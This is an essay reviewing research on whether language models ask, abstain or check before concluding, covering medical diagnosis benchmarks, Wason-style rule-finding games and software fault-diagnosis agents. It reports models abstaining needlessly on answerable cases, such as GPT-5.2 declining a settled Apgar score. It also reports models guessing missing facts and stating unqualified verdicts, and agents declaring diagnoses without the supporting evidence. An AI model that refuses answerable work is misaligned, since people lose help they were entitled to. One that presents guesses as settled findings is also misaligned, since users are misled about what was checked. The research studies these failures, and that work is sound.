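*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a test in which a model can ask for more information before diagnosing a patient, as a doctor often can. It uses 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, each divided into three to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms and continuing with history and examinations. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged the whole note insufficient. The model reads one section at a time and can ask for more, abstain, or make a diagnosis, which ends the case.

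When the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, the vast majority of diagnoses came too early. In cases where the psychiatrists needed more than the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information about a quarter of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time. Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made at the right point. The models may have diagnosed early partly because the prompt asked them for a diagnosis, and they had no chance to revise it afterward.

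Presacan and colleagues then told the models to diagnose only when they had enough evidence, to ask when more information might help, and to abstain at the end if they still did not have enough. The models waited longer, and more of their diagnoses came at the right point. But they left many patients undiagnosed whose notes contained enough evidence.

The same trade-off appeared when models saw the whole note at once and were allowed to abstain. Most of the nine models still diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient cases. Since about nine in ten notes were sufficient, using that model for 100 patients would mean withholding roughly 50 justified diagnoses to avoid at most ten unjustified ones. The figures for insufficient notes are less certain because they come from only about 100 cases, and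 the two psychiatrists disagreed about sufficiency in nearly 10% of all notes.

### When the missing facts make no difference

Sometimes a conclusion holds even though a fact is missing. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

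Suppose a 65-year-old man has had a stroke and his notes leave out the other conditions. His score must be between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If the notes leave out the stroke too, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, and we can't tell from the notes whether he is at high risk.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, turn this into a general check. If T is the threshold, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores that the missing facts allow, then

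- the patient meets the criterion if S_min ≥ T
- the patient does not meet it if S_max < T
- nobody can tell yet if S_min < T ≤ S_max

The man with the stroke has three unknown conditions, which allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Because each condition can only add points, checking the two extremes covers all eight. In other problems, a model may have to check each possibility to see whether it changes the conclusion. The model doesn't always need to identify the true possibility. If a backup job, a memory leak and heavy traffic would each justify waking the on-call engineer, the model can recommend doing so without knowing why the server is slow.

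Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases based on 16 medical scores and tested eight models, each only on the scores it could explain correctly. The models were almost always right when the cases were complete. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned strongly against mistakes.

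| Model | Missing facts make no difference | Missing facts leave the question open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

GPT-5.2 made the over-cautious mistake on the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition on five signs worth up to two points each. The description gave four of the signs, which added up to 7, and a total of 7 or more is normal. The model declined to answer because the fifth sign, muscle tone, was missing, even though it could not have lowered the total.

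The opposite mistake was much more common. Of 125 wrong answers given with step-by-step reasoning, 102 came from filling in missing facts with plausible values. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was asked whether a case of pancreatitis was severe, which requires at least three of eight test results to be abnormal. Four results were normal and four were missing. Gemini wrote that at least three of the missing results would have to be abnormal, called this unlikely, and answered that the case did not meet the criterion.

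Gemini's answer of "not met" may have been a sensible guess, since if each of the four missing results independently had a 10% chance of being abnormal, the chance of at least three being abnormal would be under 0.4%. But five of the 16 possible combinations of results would make the case severe, and a doctor who reads an unqualified "not met" may not order the missing tests. Gemini could have said that the case was probably not severe and named the four results needed to decide.

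Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention. Llama 4 Maverick fits this pattern, but Gemini 3 Pro improved by 24 points on the open cases and stayed perfect on the others. The samples are small, with 21 to 32 cases of each kind per model. The test also treats anything the notes leave out as unknown, whereas a doctor might reasonably assume that a colleague would have mentioned a stroke.

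### The effect of an "unknown" option

Models may also abstain because the prompt offers that option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic puzzles that state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The facts always settled the answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it about a third of the time. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, an extra "Unknown" option made little difference.

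Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention rather than to express real doubt. Their evidence only partly supports this. One model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so it used even this odd word to express doubt. The researchers also removed the extra option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model can solve a share k of the puzzles and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% implies that k is 32%. On this estimate, the models would have been guessing on about two thirds of the puzzles on which they had abstained.

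However, when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time, even though every puzzle had an answer. The distinction matters because a model that can't work out an answer may only need more time, while one that lacks a fact needs outside evidence. The models also abstained more on puzzles that needed more steps, which suggests that they treated difficulty as missing information. They did choose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of puzzles where it was correct. In the Gemma 4 family, larger chat models were less likely to abstain needlessly.

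### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen each one. A standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, due to Alan Turing, is the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that a model whose probabilities match its training text will be wrong at least about that often. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering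 "I don't know".

Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on benchmarks, where the scoring discourages answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

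Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). On average, a guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so abstaining is better, while one with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The group published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

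Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for the idea that incentives matter. They tested the open model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved while the model was learning from example answers and human preferences, but it got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct.

### Would a penalty be enough?

Current models largely ignore a penalty that appears only in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and answers the rest correctly averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points, while a model that never answers gets zero. Direct instructions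 to abstain partly worked for Handler and colleagues, so Mohamadi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that prompts cannot override training. A model may follow such an instruction without working out what a numerical penalty implies.

Penalties have much more effect when they are part of the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards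 for abstaining can cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These results support the incentive argument, but they also suggest that changing benchmarks will help only if developers change their training in response. Developers can also make progress without new benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, even though most benchmarks still rewarded guessing at the time. That may be partly because a model that has learned more facts has less need to guess.

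A penalty also works only as well as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, it will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose a point per question on average. Such overconfidence is common, as the previous section described. Training with penalties may improve these estimates. Models trained with moderate penalties learned to abstain on most of the hard logic puzzles and few of the easy ones. But all of those puzzles had answers, so this training could teach a model to recognise questions that are hard for it without teaching it to recognise when information is missing.

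The scoring doesn't explain every error either. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's limited ability. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, since a model can hedge or ask a question. Under their scheme, a model asked about the dog's medicine would get zero points for "I don't know" and no more for asking how much the dog weighs, although that question would let the owner work out the dose.

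## When a test is possible, do models try to prove themselves wrong?

A model that lacks the fact that would settle its hypothesis can sometimes get it with a test, such as asking a question, searching a log or running an experiment. But some tests would give the same result whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it matters which test the model chooses.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. People tended to start with a guess such as "even numbers rising by two". Someone with that guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. But the rule was "any rising numbers". More tests like these can't tell the two rules apart, because every set that fits the guess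 also fits the real rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would tell them apart, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Of the 29 people, six got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 got it eventually. The six who were right first time had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists came to call the preference for tests that fit one's guess "confirmation bias".

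### When a positive test is the right one

A positive test checks a case that the current hypothesis predicts will come out "yes", and a negative test checks one that it predicts will come out "no". In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that positive tests are not always a mistake. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain in *FALSIFYBENCH* that which kind of test can refute a wrong hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the real rule.

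| Guess | Real rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Any rising numbers | Negative only: 1, 2, 3 gets an unexpected "yes" |
| Any rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | Positive only: 1, 2, 3 gets an unexpected "no" |
| Even numbers | Any rising numbers | Both: 6, 4, 2 gets an unexpected "no" and 1, 2, 3 an unexpected "yes" |

When a guess is too broad, negative tests can't show that it is wrong. Someone who guesses "any rising numbers" might try 6, 4, 2, but that set breaks both the guessed rule and the narrower true rule, so they get the "no" they expected.

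Suppose any heavy disk use slows a server down, but an engineer suspects only the backup job. Running the backup at noon is a positive test, and the server will slow down as predicted every time. Copying a large file while the backups are off is a negative test, and the resulting slowdown would show that the guess is too narrow. Testers usually need both kinds of test because they don't know in advance whether their guess is too narrow or too broad.

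### Forty-five tests of a number rule

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's task into 80 games for language models. Each begins with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "no number is larger than the one before". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes three numbers, and is told whether those numbers follow the hidden rule, but not whether its guess is right.

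If the hidden rule is "contains a prime" and the model guesses "all prime", every all-prime set it tries, such as 5, 17, 19, will get a "yes". The set 5, 4, 8 would refute the guess, because it also gets a "yes" but isn't all prime. If the hidden rule were "all prime" and the guess were "contains a prime", 5, 4, 8 would be a positive test, and the "no" it got would refute the guess.

The researchers tested eight models. They count eleven because they ran the three sizes of Qwen3 both with and without "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

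| Model | Right before any test | Right at some point in the game | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 21% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, without → with thinking | 1% → 9% | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, without → with thinking | 18% → 13% | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, without → with thinking | 23% → 15% | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |
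| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (thinking) | 8% | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 11% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 9% | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. GPT-4o found the rule in nine games, each time with the guess it made before its first test, so it gained nothing from testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in seven games before testing and in 51 more afterwards.

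All three Qwen3 models were more successful with thinking mode on, even though they ran a smaller share of negative tests. They must have improved in some other way, perhaps by drawing better conclusions from the answers they got.

The success rates may overstate how well the models knew the rules, because a game counts as a success if any guess matches the hidden rule. A model could state the right rule, abandon it in the next round and still be counted as successful.

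### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had used to help people with Wason's task. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the previous example and test a set with the opposite feature. After 2, 4, 6, it might try odd numbers or falling ones. Dual-Goal tells the model to find two rules, one for sets called DAX, which follow the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The model needs examples of MED to work out the second rule, so it has a reason to test sets that break the hidden rule.

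The paper reports that these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those averages cover only the six models in thinking mode. These models reached 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. The other five models, which ran without thinking mode, started at 19%, rose to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B without thinking mode fell from 33% to 10% with Dual-Goal, and all of its remaining successes were first guesses.

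Results also varied with the type of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 40% of the rules about positive and negative signs both without help and with Think-in-Opposites, but 93% with Dual-Goal. For rules about odd and even numbers, Dual-Goal lowered its success rate from 87% to 53%. There were only 15 games of each type, but a developer can't assume that an instruction that helps on average will help with every problem.

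In thinking mode, both instructions also made most models write more, so extra reasoning might explain some of the gains. But it can't explain all of them, because with Dual-Goal, Qwen3-14B's success rose from 34% to 58% even though it wrote almost the same amount per turn as before.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether negative tests explain the models' success. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of the rules that fitted the first set and told them that all were equally likely. Although these games allowed only four tests, the models succeeded in 69% to 79% of them. They also ran far more negative tests than before, without special instructions. Adding Think-in-Opposites doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models but hardly changed their success rate.

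Models seem to choose better tests when they can see the alternatives. Someone comparing "all prime" with "contains a prime" can easily find a set that separates them, such as 5, 4, 8, but would have no particular reason to try it after thinking only of "all prime". If so, part of the apparent bias in testing is a failure to generate rival hypotheses, like the missing diagnoses in the medical cases. However, the games with a list were also easier because the model could pick a rule instead of inventing one.

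### Training the habit

Because instructions are easy to forget, Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then trained models to propose such tests without it. On number rules not in the training set, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above its score with the instruction. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests and to 59% after training on the larger model's tests.

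They also looked for benefits outside number games, using the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. In this test, certain objects ("blickets") control a machine. The model puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to identify both the blickets and the rule, such as "the machine needs all of them" or "any one will do". After training on its own tests in the number games, Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 77% on this task. It reached 86% without the training when the researchers gave it an adapted Think-in-Opposites instruction instead. Qwen3-8B improved by only two points after training, which could easily be chance.

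In mathematics, the smaller model benefited instead. The researchers told the models whenever an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, and 40% on a second set, Beyond AIME, compared with 33% and 30% for the original. Qwen3-32B's gains of seven and two points were not statistically significant. Neither size of model showed a clear benefit on both the Blicket test and mathematics, so the evidence for a general habit is mixed. The mathematics result also depends on outside evidence, because the researchers told the models when they were wrong, so it doesn't show that the models became better at noticing their own mistakes.

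### A game about words

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a version of Wason's task in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". A model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and guess "vertebrates". Every vertebrate it then proposes will fit the rule. It has to try something outside its guess, such as an insect, to find out that the category is wider.

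Twelve models played 100 of these games, which covered animals, plants, food, body parts and man-made objects. On each of up to 20 turns, the model could test three items or announce the rule, and it learned whether its announcement was right. A separate copy of the same model gave the answers.

GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games (75%), followed by GPT-OSS-120B (68%). DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning training, won 41%. The smallest models won few games even with reasoning training, with GPT-5-Nano at 12% and Qwen3.5-9B at 21%.

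Models that relied more on positive tests won less often (a correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the twelve models. They estimated that going from 25% to 75% positive tests divides the odds of winning by about eight, which would lower a 70% chance of winning to about 23%. Mistakes by the copy that gave the answers made little difference.

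This result follows partly from the design of the games, which favours negative tests. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-Mini compare the guess with the real rule at every turn. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so only a negative test could have refuted it. Llama 4 Maverick refuted its own guess with 18% of its tests, and GPT-OSS-20B with 59%.

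GPT-OSS-20B refuted its guesses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat, which did so 50% of the time, but it won fewer games. A refutation shows only that a guess is wrong, and the model still has to think of a better one. In lost games, models more often guessed categories that only partly overlapped with the right one. Some also guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GLM-5 made at least one such guess in 98% of the games it lost.

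### What the two studies say together

The two studies measure testing differently, so ratios are given here as percentages. Without special instructions, the models in the study by Jhaveri and colleagues ran positive tests 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That is close to the range for models without reasoning training in the word games, where the best reasoning models ran far fewer positive tests. In Wason's original task, people who found the rule at their first announcement ran positive tests 36% of the time, and the rest did so 81% of the time.

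The results on reasoning appear to conflict. Thinking mode did not increase the share of negative tests in the number games, but the stronger reasoning models in the word games ran many more of them. One reason may be that Jhaveri and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in the same Qwen3 models, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, and GPT-5.2-Chat differs from DeepSeek-V3.1 in much more than reasoning. Models in the word games were also told when a rule they announced was wrong, which may have prompted them to explore more widely.

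Bertolazzi and colleagues object that Jhaveri and colleagues did not track how each guess related to the hidden rule. The objection is fair because some of the number rules were narrow, such as "all end with 1", so a positive test was sometimes the best choice but still counted against the model in the ratio. But only Jhaveri and colleagues changed how the models tested and then measured the effect on success, so their experiment is better evidence that changing a model's approach to testing can help, although it doesn't show that negative tests were the reason.

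### Looking for the cause of a software fault

In a number game, every test takes no effort and gives a clear answer, unlike in most practical work. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent receives the original bug report, any logs that came with it and the code from before the repair. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, and the researchers compare its answer with the blocks that human experts identified.

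GPT-6 Astra identified 72.6% of the blocks on average and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 71.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. An older model, o4-mini, identified 42.1%. Success depended heavily on the starting clues. When the report included no usable trace of the crash, GPT-6 Astra identified 94.8% of the blocks if the report named a faulty function and 65.6% if it named none of the faulty code.

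Jiang and colleagues describe the main problem as tunnel vision, in which an agent settles on a plausible explanation early and keeps looking for more detail in the same place. In one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps many machines in agreement, one machine had data after a restart that the others lacked. Much of the bug report was about how the machines elect a leader, so agents often searched only the folder containing the election code. The main fault was outside that folder, in a shutdown function that kept old data in memory. Agents that searched only the election folder could not find that function, and they produced coherent but wrong explanations from what they did find.

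Diagnosing another ZooKeeper bug depended on finding one error message in a log. Successful and failed runs both opened that log early, but the successful runs searched it for "Exception", which would reveal an error of any kind. The failed runs searched for messages about elections or read particular lines, and missed the error. Searching for election messages is much like trying 8, 10, 12, because a log is likely to contain them whether or not the election code is at fault.

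Jiang and colleagues examined 124 runs to measure how often agents changed direction. In only 26 runs (21%) did the final diagnosis include neither of the first two files the agent had opened. Nine of the 80 successful runs (11%) fit this description. These numbers are weaker evidence of tunnel vision than they look, because agents have no reason to move on when the bug is easy and their first idea is right. By subtraction, 71 of the 98 runs whose diagnosis included at least one of the first two files succeeded, compared with nine of the 26 that moved on. The low rate of moving on therefore partly reflects how often the first idea was right. The individual cases are better evidence that agents also keep to their first idea when it is wrong.

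Agents rarely had an easy way to test whether their diagnosis was right. A programmer fixing a small program can run it to see whether the fault is gone, but a failure that involves several machines restarting in a particular order is hard to reproduce. Even when agents could run the code, they sometimes tried to recreate the whole incident and gave up, when they could have tested one small part of their explanation. Jiang and colleagues argue that the logs, error messages and documentation often contain enough information to check a diagnosis, provided the agent compares them systematically.

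A poor diagnosis may be worse than none. In a small trial with six bugs, the researchers asked a second agent to repair the fault. It edited the right block in 50% of attempts when given a good diagnosis, 11% when given none, and 0% when given a poor one.

### Correct answers without the key fact

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stop investigating too early but still reach the right diagnosis. The researchers caused 754 faults in two test websites, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded what each diagnostic tool would show, so every agent could investigate exactly the same incidents. Each agent chose which logs, settings and connections to look at, then picked the faulty component and the type of fault from lists.

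For each fault, experts also listed the facts needed to support the diagnosis and allowed for different ways of establishing them. Whether an agent identified the fault correctly was therefore a separate question from whether its evidence was complete.

GLM-5.1 did best of the eleven models on the shop, diagnosing 78% of the faults correctly, and GPT-5 did best on the ticket service, with 68%. GPT-5 also scored 68% on the shop. But its evidence was incomplete for nearly half of its correct diagnoses on each site (33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of all ticket cases).

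Models were right less often when they missed some of the evidence. Based on the published percentages, GPT-5 was right in about 90% of the shop cases where it had collected all the evidence, but in only about 54% of the rest. For Qwen3-14B, a weaker model, the figures were about 60% and 20%. Some of this difference is probably because harder faults make both the evidence and the answer more difficult to find. Still, anyone who sees only the final answers can't tell which correct diagnoses were supported by evidence and which were lucky.

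Wang and colleagues checked 100 of these correct but incomplete investigations, by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. In 73, the agent stopped as soon as it saw a telling error message or event, without looking at the setting or component behind it. In 22, the evidence it had seen also fit other faults, so it effectively guessed. In the remaining five, the agent established the cause in a valid way that the experts had not listed.

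The agent's reasoning was acceptable in some of the 73 cases. If a message nearly always has the same cause, a diagnosis based on it will usually be right. But the agent never checked which setting was wrong, and an engineer needs to know that to make the repair.

Three of the cases show what was missing:

- **A mismatched label.** The shop's shipping service was sending requests to programs labelled "shipping_service", and none were receiving them. The agent correctly reported a mismatch but never looked at the programs' actual label, which was "shippingservice".
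- **A wrong port.** The ticket site's login service was trying to reach its database through port 34001. The agent confirmed that this connection failed and correctly blamed the port number. It never checked which port the database was using, which was 3306.
- **A delay in the code.** The slowest responses from the shop's product catalogue had gone from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

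In the second case, the agent did run a test, but the connection would also have failed if the database had crashed. Looking up the database's port could have proved the agent wrong. In the third, a slow network could have produced similar delays, and reading the code would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

Wang and colleagues describe related mistakes by agents that gave wrong diagnoses. Some agents found one faulty-looking component and stopped, and others kept following an idea after a test had counted against it. Some created misleading evidence. For example, an agent might test a connection using the wrong port, get a genuine failure and treat it as a symptom of the original fault. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

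Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps per case on the shop, nearly three times as many as GPT-5, but 45% of its tool calls exactly repeated earlier ones. It collected complete evidence in only 19% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in 39%.

The software around the model made a large difference. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls and in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, with the same limit of 50 tool calls. On the ticket service, the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 38% in the simple loop to 81% in Codex, and correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67%. Codex also used about 60% more tokens. GLM-5.1 could evidently make many of the checks it skipped in the simple loop.

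## How can a model be made to check before it concludes?

Developers can get a model to check more by changing what surrounds it, as GLM-5.1's improvement in Codex suggests. The simplest method is to ask the model to check. Developers can also build the check into the program that runs the model, refuse to accept a conclusion until a check has passed, or use statistics to limit how often false hypotheses are accepted.

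### Asking for a check

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use Claude, contains several instructions for checking before concluding. One, which begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened", is to read a file before answering questions about it. Another, for research, is to develop several competing hypotheses and record Claude's confidence. For agents that handle customer records, Anthropic recommends telling Claude to report a check as done only if a tool result showed this before Claude acted. Otherwise, Claude should name whoever told it about the check. It should also say when it skipped a required check or got the result too late.

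*Superpowers*, an open-source project by Jesse Vincent and colleagues at Prime Radiant, packages similar instructions as "skills", text files that a coding agent loads when a task requires them. Its debugging skill guides the agent through a four-phase search for the root cause, and another has it verify a repair before declaring success. A third has it write a test, watch the test fail, write the code and watch the test pass. The failure matters because a test that passes without the new code can't show that the code works.

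Little published evidence shows that these particular instructions help. Anthropic claims in its guide that asking Claude to check its answer against stated criteria catches errors reliably, but gives no measurements. It also notes that the instructions for customer records don't enforce anything. Vincent and colleagues call their skills "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions", but a skill is text that a model can disregard. The project is popular, with over 271,000 stars on GitHub, but its main page gives no test results.

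Instructions can change how a model investigates, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Cautious prompts reduced premature answers to medical questions, though they sometimes made models abstain needlessly. The Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts helped reasoning models find number rules.

An instruction to check can also become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove requests such as "double-check your answer" because Opus 5 already checks its work. These requests make it check again, which uses more tokens without improving the result. Anthropic gives no figures for this either, but the claim fits the finding that reasoning models gain almost nothing from judging their own finished answers.

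Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explores too much, so Anthropic offers an instruction to choose an approach and commit to it unless new information contradicts it. The same instruction could worsen the problem in a model that already commits too early.

### Building in a search for rivals

A program can make certain steps happen even if the model would otherwise skip them. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system called SIA that diagnoses technical faults by questioning the user. SIA divides the work among three roles, all filled by the same language model. In the paper's example, an apartment's water pump sometimes fails to start because its starting capacitor, which helps the motor begin to turn, is worn.

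1. A "reasoner" asks the owner questions one at a time and proposes a cause, such as a faulty pressure switch.
2. An "investigator" lists possible causes from the owner's first description. It gives each a weight and adds an entry for "other cause". Then it goes through the owner's answers in order.
3. Before the investigator considers each answer, a "challenger" names an observation that would count against the leading cause. If the leader is a permanent blockage, normal water flow once the pump is running would count against it.
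4. The investigator changes the weights only if an answer contains new information. It can also add a missing cause, but it has to quote the answer that supports it.
5. Suppose the investigator now favours the capacitor while the reasoner still favours the switch. The challenger asks whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch.
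6. If the two agree, the program still looks for a rival that nobody has challenged, such as something mechanical that stops the motor from turning.
7. The reasoner's diagnosis stands unless the investigator can cite an observation that favours a different one, and a separate check confirms the citation.

Marozzo and Liò tested this on 100 solved cases from technical forums, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. A diagnosis scored 100 if it named the right part and the right fault, and less if it was only close.

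| Method | Average score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 67.3 | 0 |
| Reason, then answer | 67.5 | 0 |
| Reason and ask questions | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts (explore many lines of reasoning) | 61.5 | 2.5 |
| SIA | 79.2 | 5.2 |

Reasoning alone added almost nothing, asking questions as well added about five points, and SIA's structure and extra questions added another six. SIA's lead over reasoning with questions was similar when other models ran the investigation (6.2 points with GPT-5.6 Terra and 7.7 with Claude Sonnet 5). However, Gemini also played the user and graded the answers, so the scores depend heavily on one model's judgement.

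SIA's score fell to 74.0 without the challenger's criticism, to 75.0 without the follow-up questions, and only to 78.5 without the changes in weights. The changes in weights may matter less partly because a single answer can change the relative weights of two causes by at most a factor of two. In the server example, the log showing that the backups were off should reduce the backup job's probability from 50% to 5%, but under SIA's limit it would fall only to 33%.

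Even with these steps, SIA often listed a better candidate than the one it chose. It would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best one. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten cases, SIA adopted it in two.

### Auditing the evidence before the verdict

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that measured verifier gain, studied how agents fail before designing their checks. They collected 5,000 runs in which agents looked for the source of a fault in a train-ticket website, then examined 154 wrong diagnoses by one of the agents. They found three broad kinds of mistake: the agent never collected the decisive evidence, misread it, or ignored it in its reasoning.

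In 68% of its failures, Qwen3.5-Plus had never tested the connection through which it claimed the fault had spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often had the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its failures, for example, it misunderstood what a measurement meant for the service that reported it. This mistake can make a service affected by the fault look like the source.

Lu and colleagues then built DiagGuard, which adds a data profile and two checks to an existing agent. The agent receives the profile, which describes the data it can search, before its first query. The first check is a list of common mistakes, provided at the start. The second is a review before the agent commits to a verdict, in which it must reconcile its answer with the evidence.

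In one case, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. The original agent blamed an advertising service that always produced a lot of errors, without ever checking the storage machines. With DiagGuard, the agent checked those machines and found the fault.

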